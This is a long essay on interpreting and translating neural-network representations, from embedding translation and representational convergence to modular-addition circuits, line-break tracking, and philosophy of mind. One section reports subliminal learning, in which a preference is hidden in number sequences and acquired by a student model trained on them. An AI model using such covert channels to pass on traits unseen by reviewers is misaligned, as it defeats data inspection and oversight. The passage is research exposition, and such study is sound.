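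This is a good reason not to treat a correlation of 0.87 as a translation. "Violated expectation" may be close to D in meaning, but it is still wrong about jokes. The argument is weaker if the interpreter uses distances only to find candidate pairs. In the example above, the distances match a with y. The interpreter can then test whether a and y have the same content by checking whether the same inputs activate them and whether they have the same effects.

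### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Laakso and Cottrell knew which input had produced each activation, so they knew which distances to compare. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did not need this information in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise whole passages. A model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. But each model has its own space, so two unrelated models' lists for the same passage typically have a cosine similarity of about 0. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

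Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different passages. It learns a function F₁ from the first space to the second and a function F₂ back again. In training, a further network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators learn to fool it. On its own, this would allow F₁ to scramble the passages, as long as the translated embeddings looked genuine as a group. Training therefore also keeps the average round-trip error

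E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

small. A scramble could still pass if F₂ exactly undid it. A further requirement, that passages which were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards, excludes most scrambles for the same reason that unequal distances excluded five of the six pairings of three states. In the pair of models that Jha and colleagues used to test this, leaving out either the round trip or the preserved similarities reduced the method's accuracy to about zero.

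Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating the embedding of a new passage and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the second space belonged to the same passage. Between the models GTE and GTR, it did in 91% of cases, and the correct embedding ranked between second and third on average. Without translation, its average rank was 4,084, about what guessing would give. They tried twenty such pairings of five models. Six of these are weak tests of the method, because both models derive from the same earlier network and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other fourteen, accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%.

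The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages, but they also worked well on tweets. In eighteen of the twenty pairings, they picked the right tweet out of 800 at least 87% of the time. They were much less reliable on medical records. One translator found the right record out of 8,192 only 1% of the time, although its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the right embeddings. Medical records presumably resemble one another so much that a translation can be close to the right record and still be closer to a thousand wrong ones. Translation from GTE to CLIP, a model trained partly on images, was not much better than guessing. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

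These results are still striking, because the method wasn't told which embeddings belonged together, but they don't show that structure alone can yield words. Jha and colleagues did extract information from the embeddings of company emails, and for some pairs of models an AI judge found that the recovered text revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. But to get that text, they first translated the embeddings into the space of a model they could query, then used an existing tool to turn that model's embeddings into English.

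### How much structure different models share

vec2vec can only work if separately trained models arrange their embeddings in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had proposed that this is a general tendency. They conjectured that neural networks with different training data and objectives, including networks that see only images and networks that read only text, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. One of their reasons is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn to do more have fewer ways to differ.

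Huh and colleagues' main measure tests whether a vision model and a language model place the same items near each other. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the share of the ten that appear in both lists, so two shared items give 0.2. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the average score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference. They also pointed out that two models can't fully converge if their inputs carry different information, and asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

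Other measures compare all the similarities in the two spaces at once, and these also seemed to show convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of this came from the size of the models. Longer activations produce higher scores on such measures even for unrelated data. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, repeated the whole calculation many times, and took the score τ that only 5% of the results exceeded. A real score s then became

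(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s was below τ. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2. For one common overall measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near which, though not on how far apart they are, and they presented this as a refinement of the earlier hypothesis rather than a refutation.

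You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agree about distances but doubt that models match only in their close neighbours. For each model, they connected all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also grew with model size, but it is less independent evidence than it seems, because such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Their result about distances is clearer. They gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the two models. When a 10% difference removed most of a link's weight, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their former level. When a 1% difference did so, they fell to less than 6%. Any stricter test lowers the scores, but this one also flattened the trend for larger models to agree more.

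The example with distances of 2, 3 and 4 therefore looks optimistic for a vision model and a language model. If the two models share neighbours but not exact distances, an interpreter has less information and will need many more states to find a unique pairing.

Even on neighbours, vision and language models agree only roughly. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, so a car's neighbours might include almost any vehicle. In a much larger collection, a vision model finds cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that part of this fall is an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of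 millions must be much closer than ten out of a thousand. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test. Longer captions improved agreement between pictures and text only up to a length of 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests do not. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of one scene,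 and a raw score doesn't separate this from their agreement about the scene itself. Researchers agree that a vision model and a language model match each other much less closely than two models of the same kind. Matching across different kinds of system is therefore most reliable for broad categories such as vehicles and animals. It is least reliable for fine distinctions, such as the one D makes between a deceptive cadence and the punchline of a joke.

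### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Distances between a system's states show how they are arranged, but not what anyone could learn from one of them. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) translated messages between AI agents based on what someone could learn from each message. Researchers had begun to train pairs of agents that cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. A message might give a car's exact position or only indicate that the car is entering the intersection, and nobody could tell which by looking at the numbers.

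Andreas and colleagues count two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. After a message z, a listener in situation x_b gives each possible situation x_a of the speaker a probability, p(x_a | z, x_b). The mismatch between a machine message z and a human phrase z′ is

Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) log [p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b)]

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible situations. It is zero if the two sets of beliefs are identical. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest average mismatch over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur.

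Andreas and colleagues illustrate their choice of beliefs over actions with two small languages. One has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. Suppose the translator has to translate the word for the hexagon, which is large. The other shape with many sides is small, and the shape with few sides is large. "Many" leaves the listener giving the hexagon a probability of one half, a mismatch of log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its mismatch is infinite, but a translator who cared only about success would choose it because it leads the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues choose "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about what the machine is communicating.

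This choice can reduce the players' reward, but there is a proven limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average mismatch is at most ε, a listener who chooses the best action for their beliefs loses at most √(2ε) on average. For a mismatch of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For "many", the formula gives about 1.2, which exceeds the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing. A listener who hears "many" can only guess which lever to pull.

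In games about colours and pictures of birds, this method beat one that chose the phrase people most often used in the same situations. The driving game was harder. A simulated human listener had to pick the speaker's real situation from two candidates. It was right 57% of the time with translated machine messages, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written. Someone who relied on these translations would therefore often misunderstand the machine. The simulated listener agreed with real people's judgements in this game only 77% of the time.

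The same criterion could help with interpreting D, since Andreas and colleagues suggest treating any network in which one part encodes something for another as a game between a speaker and a listener. An interpreter could then work out what a high value of D should lead a listener to believe about the input. The listener should expect a deceptive cadence or a legal exception but not a joke. Describing D as "violated expectation" would lead the listener to expect jokes as well, and the formula would measure how serious this error is. To calculate this, the interpreter needs a large collection of inputs and a record of when D rises, but not a name for what the inputs that raise D have in common.

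Andreas and colleagues choose translations from a fixed list of phrases, so their method always returns something, as the Jacobian lens does, but the remaining mismatch shows how poorly the best phrase fits. If every phrase in a very long list left a large mismatch, that would be decent evidence that D is untranslatable for now. A small mismatch would be less conclusive, because Quine's indeterminacy remains ("rabbit" and "rabbit stage" lead to the same beliefs about what is in view) and a phrase that fits what activates D could still be wrong about what D does to the model's output.

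### What a match proves

A match in structure is also weaker evidence about the inside of a system than it appears. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who compare brains with neural networks by their patterns of similarity can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism. Suppose two networks sort photographs of animals in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network might recognise the animals by their shape and the other by the ground. Their distances could agree almost perfectly, even though one represents cows and the other represents grass. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference. An interpreter who matches states by distance therefore needs inputs in which contents that usually occur together appear separately, just as a test of D needs surprises that aren't deceptive promises or cadences.

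If the match survives such tests, it is reasonable to conclude that both systems draw the same distinction. A tool that looks for features can produce artefacts, but the same artefact is unlikely to turn up in several models that different companies trained on different data. A match across such models would therefore be evidence that D is not an artefact. Researchers could also use what they learned about D in one model to predict what its counterpart does in another.

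But the interpreter would still not have a translation, which has to end in an expression the interpreter understands. Pierucci and colleagues separate whether different models share a representation from whether humans can interpret it, because two models could agree on a distinction that no human makes. Agreement among models may even be a poor guide to human concepts, since the models learn from similar text by similar methods, and people learn differently.

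Matching can produce a translation only if one side is a person or a system that people can already read. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange colours much as human perception does, though the models have only read about them. An interpreter could use this agreement to pair a model's unlabelled colour states with shades that people see and name. D has no known human counterpart, but an interpreter could still measure its distance from states that do. If D were nearer to "exception" than to "surprise", for example, the interpreter would know which phrases to test first.

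## Explaining a representation without translating it

Researchers can explain a state from the outside without putting its content into words. To explain D, they would first locate it by specifying a direction at a particular layer that other people can find again. They would describe its geometry, for example whether D stands alone or is one point on a curve of related states. They would then trace which earlier parts of the network produce D, and alter it to see what changes later in the network. Finally, they would use this account to predict how the model behaves on untested inputs.

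*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field that explains networks by their internal workings, divides the job in much the same way. Researchers break the network into components, describe what activates each one and what effects it has, and then validate these descriptions. Validation deserves the most attention, because it is easy to invent a description that fits the examples one has already seen.

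### Testing a state by changing it

Suppose researchers suspect that D makes the model go back and restate what it has just written. Let Z be the quantity they have located, z its value on some text, δ the amount they add to it, and Y the outcome, here that the model restates itself. Pierucci and colleagues write the test as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The word "do" means the researchers set the quantity themselves rather than looking for texts in which it happened to have that value. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain. Some internal features are like the needle. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which the features of a sparse autoencoder followed recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

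In an ablation, researchers replace the state with a reference value instead of adding to it. Zero is not always a suitable reference. If a quantity normally stays around 5, setting it to zero puts the network in a condition that never arises in normal use, and the resulting damage may be unrelated to what the quantity represents.

The difference between the two probabilities could come from disturbing the model at all, so the push along D has to be compared with pushes along random directions. Suppose the model restates itself in 10% of texts when left alone and in 60% after the push along D. If random pushes raise the rate to 55%, restating is mostly how this model reacts to being disturbed, but if they raise it only to 12%, the effect is specific to D. The random pushes must be as large as the push along D, since larger changes usually do more damage, and the comparison should use the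 same texts throughout.

Researchers also need fresh data. If they test 10,000 features with a method that gives a false alarm once in a thousand tries, about ten features will seem to have an effect by luck. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the candidate and the outcome on one set of texts, and then testing them on another with a procedure fixed in advance. To measure the strength of the evidence, they suggest the Bayes factor,

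BF = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

where H₀ attributes the changes to the context and to general disturbance, and H₁ adds an effect specific to the candidate. With a factor of 20, the data are twenty times as probable if the specific effect exists. That may still be too little. If only one feature in a hundred has such an effect, the initial odds of 1 to 99 rise to about 1 to 5, and the researchers should go on testing.

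### A network that adds on a circle

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. We can get the answer by turning the numbers into angles. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. The network, which had the same general design as a language model, received two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes after 6. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

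They found that the network had learned to place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113 (in radians, where 2π is a full turn), and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. For k = 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45°. To add two angles x and y, the network uses the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

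sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For the clock, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 for the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. One circle alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

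Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, to the table the network uses to encode its input numbers. The table consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network used. The step from the neurons to the answers depended on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine that the account predicts explained 93–98% of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

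The ablations matter most, because all of this could be true of a pattern that the network doesn't use. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply raised the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the error rose from far below a millionth to 5.27, which is worse than the error of about 4.7 that would result from giving every answer the same probability. It would be a strange coincidence if a mistaken account picked out the few components that the network needs and also implied that it works better without the rest.

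Although it was not developed for this purpose, the account also helped to explain the network's delayed success on new pairs, which researchers call grokking. The network soon got all its training examples right but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rather suddenly became almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular mechanism had grown gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The sudden improvement came afterwards, while training was removing the memorised answers.

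These results don't apply to every network that adds. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later work found that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that arise in simpler networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which, roughly, the frequencies with the most favorable random starting values come to dominate during training.

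Suppose someone found one of the network's states without knowing any of this. The state is high for 0, 8 and 16 and low for 4 and 12, a pattern no English word describes. If they worked out the mechanism, they would discover that the state is the cosine of the number's angle at frequency 14. That expression is a translation, since mathematics is part of the interpreter's language. An outside explanation can therefore lead people to an expression they would not have thought of.

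### How a language model tracks the length of a line

Large models do many things at once, so they are much harder to explain this completely. One of the most detailed attempts concerns line breaks. To continue text of a fixed width, a model has to track how full the current line is, although its input consists of tokens and doesn't include their lengths. The Jacobian lens experiments showed that a model can put the breaks in the right places without any number appearing in its J-space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

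In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the current line has 42 characters and ends with "also called". Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. To decide this, the model has to combine the number of characters so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

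The researchers used a close relative of a sparse autoencoder to locate the character count and found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. They also averaged the activations at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Such a curve is a manifold, a smooth shape inside a larger space.

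The network places the 150 counts along a curve that bends through six dimensions because this keeps neighbouring counts distinct and the representation compact. A straight line would have to be extremely long, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The network builds and uses the curve with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Several heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number and lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other, so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Such a head responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but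 several heads with different rotations can together tell every distance apart. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that contain the curve. This made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no comparable effect. They also replaced one count with another. If μ_c is the average activation at count c, the new activation is

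h_new = h − μ_42 + μ_c

Changing the count in this way within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The best test of the account was a prediction about an unusual input. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a place in records of code changes where a count might sensibly restart. If the account was right, an "@@" in ordinary prose should disrupt the count. When they inserted one, the model became much less likely to break the line at the right place. They compared this with 180 two-character insertions and found that most had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and insertions that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt it more.

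The researchers don't know how the model settles on one width when the earlier lines differ, or how it handles uncertainty in its count. They also say the geometric method takes researchers a lot of time and works best for known quantities that vary continuously. The method therefore looks unpromising for D, since nobody knows which quantity to vary.

The researchers began with simple probes. One assumed that the network represents the count along a straight line, and it predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), even though the network uses a curve. So a probe can predict well and still be wrong about the form of a representation. They also probed for quantities that the network doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress only after they had found the features without using labels and followed the connections between them.

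### A preference hidden in numbers

In both studies, people could name the result the network was computing. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to a case where reading fails completely. A language model with some preference generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on them acquires the preference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for instance, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal. In one setting, the share of answers to this question that mention wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%,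 although a person reading the training data would find nothing about wolves in it.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input x, its output changes by about J(x)Δ_T, where J(x) is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student now takes a small step towards the teacher's output on x, with squared error as the measure, its own weights change by

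Δ_S = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding up the results gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J(x)Δ_T‖²

which can't be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it usually moves partly along with it, whatever the input is about.

A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is u + v, and its liking for wolves is u. Training the teacher to like wolves raises u by 1, which also raises its answer about numbers by 1. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights is then trained to match the new answer, and the simplest way to do so is to raise both weights by 0.5. Its liking for wolves rises by half as much as the teacher's did, although it trained only on numbers. The argument depends on the shared starting point, because in a student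 with different starting weights, the answer about numbers might depend on weights that have nothing to do with wolves.

The theorem covers one small step and says little about the size of the effect after thousands of steps. It also assumes that training gave the teacher its preference, whereas the teacher in Nief and colleagues' experiments only received an instruction. Their measurements show how much the effect depends on details. They used LoRA, an inexpensive training method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to them:

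W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. The table below gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves, for a student given the same standard instructions in training and testing.

| Rank r | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
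| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32, falling to 12.9%, when they tested the model without the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This is well supported for the openly available models they tested, but less certain for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

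They also located the preference inside the student. Most of the effect remained for cats and eagles when they switched on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction, and the effect vanished when they switched it on everywhere else instead. Copying the outputs of certain early components into an untrained model with a different instruction gave that model the preference too.

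Researchers know less about how the numbers carry the preference. Nief and colleagues cite two proposals by others. One is that the model's words share internal parts, so making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated number such as 087 more likely. The other is that the effect depends on the few places where a teacher with the preference produces a different digit from a teacher without it. The effect disappeared when the student's training left out those places, which supports the second proposal.

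So an explanation can succeed where reading the data doesn't work at all. The preference itself can still be translated. People can't read it in the numbers that carry it, but anyone can discover it by asking the student about animals, and "likes wolves" describes it well enough.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

People offer many things as explanations of a neural network, from a correlation to a detailed wiring diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four criteria:

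- **Model-level:** It concerns the network itself, rather than a larger system that combines the network with tools, prompts or other programs.
- **Ontic:** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** It follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, and "the heart exists to pump blood" states a purpose, but neither describes the steps.
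- **Falsifiable:** Some possible observation would count against it.

The account of addition on a circle does well by these standards. It would have been false, for example, if the network had kept working without the five frequencies. The line-length account is nearly as good, but it doesn't fully explain how the model arrives at a width. The explanation of subliminal learning has a larger gap, because nobody has shown in detail why correcting a few digits should change the weights that affect which animal the model names as its favourite.

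Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the steps of the explanation to match the steps in the network, which they call explanatory faithfulness. A child who adds two numbers on paper and subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more will always get the same answer as a perfectly trained network, but that procedure wrongly describes a network that adds by rotating angles. Researchers can only discover the difference by comparing the intermediate results.

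The ontic criterion is the hardest to apply. The designers of a sparse autoencoder assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, so a feature it finds may reflect these assumptions more than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there is no obvious test for whether a feature is real. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's successful new predictions would be a miracle if the things it describes didn't exist in some form. The argument is fairly persuasive for the counting heads, because few people would have guessed that "@@" disturbs a model's line breaks. It is weak for a feature whose only support is a list of the texts that activate it.

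None of the four criteria requires naming what a state represents. An explanation of D could meet all four while referring to D only by its coordinates. Whether it would also capture D's content is a separate question.

### Looking for untranslated representations

Pierucci and colleagues propose using this kind of explanation to search for states like D. Their proposal depends on separating designation, which only picks out a state, from interpretation, which describes in human concepts what distinction the state draws. Astronomers can similarly list a radio source by its position and measure it for years before they know what it is.

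Instead of starting with a property they can name, such as "deception", and looking for a state to match, Pierucci and colleagues start with the state. A candidate for an untranslated representation has to meet three criteria:

- Researchers can find the same state again across a defined range of contexts.
- Interventions show that it matters to the network's computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the state itself remains stable.

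D would meet the third criterion if three tools labelled it "surprise", "contrast" and "correcting a mistake", even though the same inputs kept activating it and pushing it kept having the same effect. A candidate becomes stronger if unrelated methods also find it, if its position relative to other states stays the same when the inputs change in controlled ways, or if combining it with another unnamed state in a particular way reliably produces a third state.

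The paper proposes a research programme and reports no representation that meets the criteria. Its examples, including D, are hypothetical, and some would be translatable if they existed. One imagined state makes distant words in a text more likely to share a spelling feature, which is odd but easy to describe. The paper also argues that a network has more possible properties than anyone could describe, but that doesn't show a real network uses an indescribable one. The states behind modular addition, line breaks and a preference for wolves aren't candidates either, because people have found good descriptions of all of them.

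The third criterion is the weakest, since it depends on how good the interpretation methods are and how hard people have tried. This matters because researchers have explained only a small part of any large model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists incompleteness and the difficulty of working at larger scale among the field's open problems.

The line-length study shows how easily the criterion could mislead. Early on, Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they couldn't tell from the examples how the features differed. Because the features were stable and took part in the computation, and nobody could say precisely what they meant, they would have looked like good candidates. Their meaning became clear only when the researchers wrapped the same texts at many different widths and plotted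 each feature against the number of characters.

To argue that D is untranslated, researchers would have to do similar work on promises, melodies and legal rules. They could write thousands of short examples that differ in one respect at a time, such as how strong the expectation is, how late it fails, or how much of what came before must be reinterpreted. If D varied with one of these, or a combination of them, it would have a human description. If it varied with none of them and its effects stayed the same, D would be a much better candidate for an untranslated feature than one that three labelling tools disagree about.

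## What an outside explanation leaves out

Suppose researchers have explained D's causes and effects without finding a human description that fits it, and D then rises on a hymn unlike any earlier example. They can trace the causes of this response too, but those causes don't show whether the response is a mistake. The hymn may belong with the deceptive cadences, or D may have risen on it in error. To decide, the researchers need to know what D is supposed to pick out.

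### Understanding and explaining

People complained that causal explanations miss something about minds long before neural networks existed. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. He used "explain" to mean connecting events through hypotheses about their causes, as a physicist does, and "understand" to mean following how one state of mind leads to another, which we can do because we think and want things ourselves. If a general orders his army to turn back at a river, a physiologist could in principle trace the nerve impulses behind the order. A historian who learns that the general believed the bridge was down understands the retreat differently, because they can see that this belief was a reason to turn back.

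The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that empathy helps historians find hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. A historian may feel sure of what a general was thinking and be wrong. A historian can also use what psychologists know about paranoia to explain a paranoid ruler's actions without being able to empathize with him.

Hempel was right about the evidence, but knowing the general's reason lets us do more than identify a cause. We can also judge that the retreat was sensible given his belief, and that the belief was false if the bridge was standing. We couldn't make either judgement from a list of nerve impulses.

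Researchers can likewise read every number in a neural network without understanding how it works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, unlike Dilthey, don't think the remedy is a view from within. They think that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and that a good explanation compresses many observations into a short form people can use to predict new ones. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is smaller than the original but nobody learns more by looking at it.

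This account fits the network that adds on a circle. The explanation is short and specifies what the states stand for, so a reader can tell a correct step from an error. A summary of D that left out its content might predict the model's output just as well, but the researchers still couldn't decide about the hymn.

### Simulation and theory

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have debated how people understand one another. According to one view, people have a theory of minds. They know, for instance, that someone who wants something and believes an action will get it tends to take that action, and they apply such knowledge much as they apply what they know about the weather. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 that people instead use their own minds as a model, by imagining themselves in the other person's situation, noticing what they would think or decide, and attributing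 that to the other person.

Simulation would explain how people predict so much about each other with so little theory. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expects the second man to be more upset, though few could state a psychological law that implies it.

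It is often hard to tell which method someone is using. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck, 2019) describes a study of a chimpanzee called Sarah. After seeing a person struggle to reach bananas, she chose a stick rather than a key, and after seeing a person stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers concluded that she had concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others immediately objected that she might have had a simple theory about what people want, imagined herself in the cage, or just learned that keys go with cages.

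If understanding depends on theory, people can hope to understand any system that behaves in regular ways, but if it depends on simulation, they can understand a system only as far as their own minds resemble it. A person can imagine expecting a cadence to close, but can't imagine having D without already making the distinction that D represents. A verbalizer is better placed because it starts as a copy of the subject model and may process an activation much as the model would, but it still has to put the result into English. A computer running an exact copy of the network simulates it perfectly, yet a person watching the computer may understand nothing. People trying to understand D therefore have to rely mostly on theory.

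### The bat's point of view

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to be a Bat?*, gives the best-known argument that theory alone can't give us a full understanding of another mind. He holds that an animal has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that animal. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, sending out high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. Imagining that we have webbed arms, catch insects in our mouths and hang upside down in an attic tells us only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. We imagine things using material from our own experience, which doesn't include sonar.

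Nagel thinks that even a complete description of a bat's brain wouldn't let us know what it is like to be a bat. Science becomes more objective by relying less on the viewpoint of any particular kind of observer. This works well for lightning, which a Martian without eyes could understand as an electrical discharge, but badly for experience, because the bat's viewpoint is what we wanted to explain.

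Nagel accepts that we can know something about bat experience. For example, we can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional perception, and suppose that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. He also hopes for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experiences to beings who can't have them, though he expects it to leave something out.

The philosopher Kathleen Akins answers him with the neuroscience of echolocation. In the moustached bat, some groups of neurons respond to particular delays between a call and its echo. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 6 milliseconds has travelled about 2 metres, to a target about 1 metre away and back. Other groups respond to the echo's change in pitch, which depends on how fast the bat and the target are approaching each other. Scientists can use such findings to work out which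 differences the bat can detect.

Researchers can also ask whether the bat combines distance, speed and wing flutter to represent an insect as something that continues to exist between echoes. Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, argues that a bat may be unable to represent the world as containing separate, lasting objects, and in that sense may have no point of view. If so, a person who imagines the bat perceiving a moth in the dark is attributing too much to it, and we needed neuroscience to discover the mistake.

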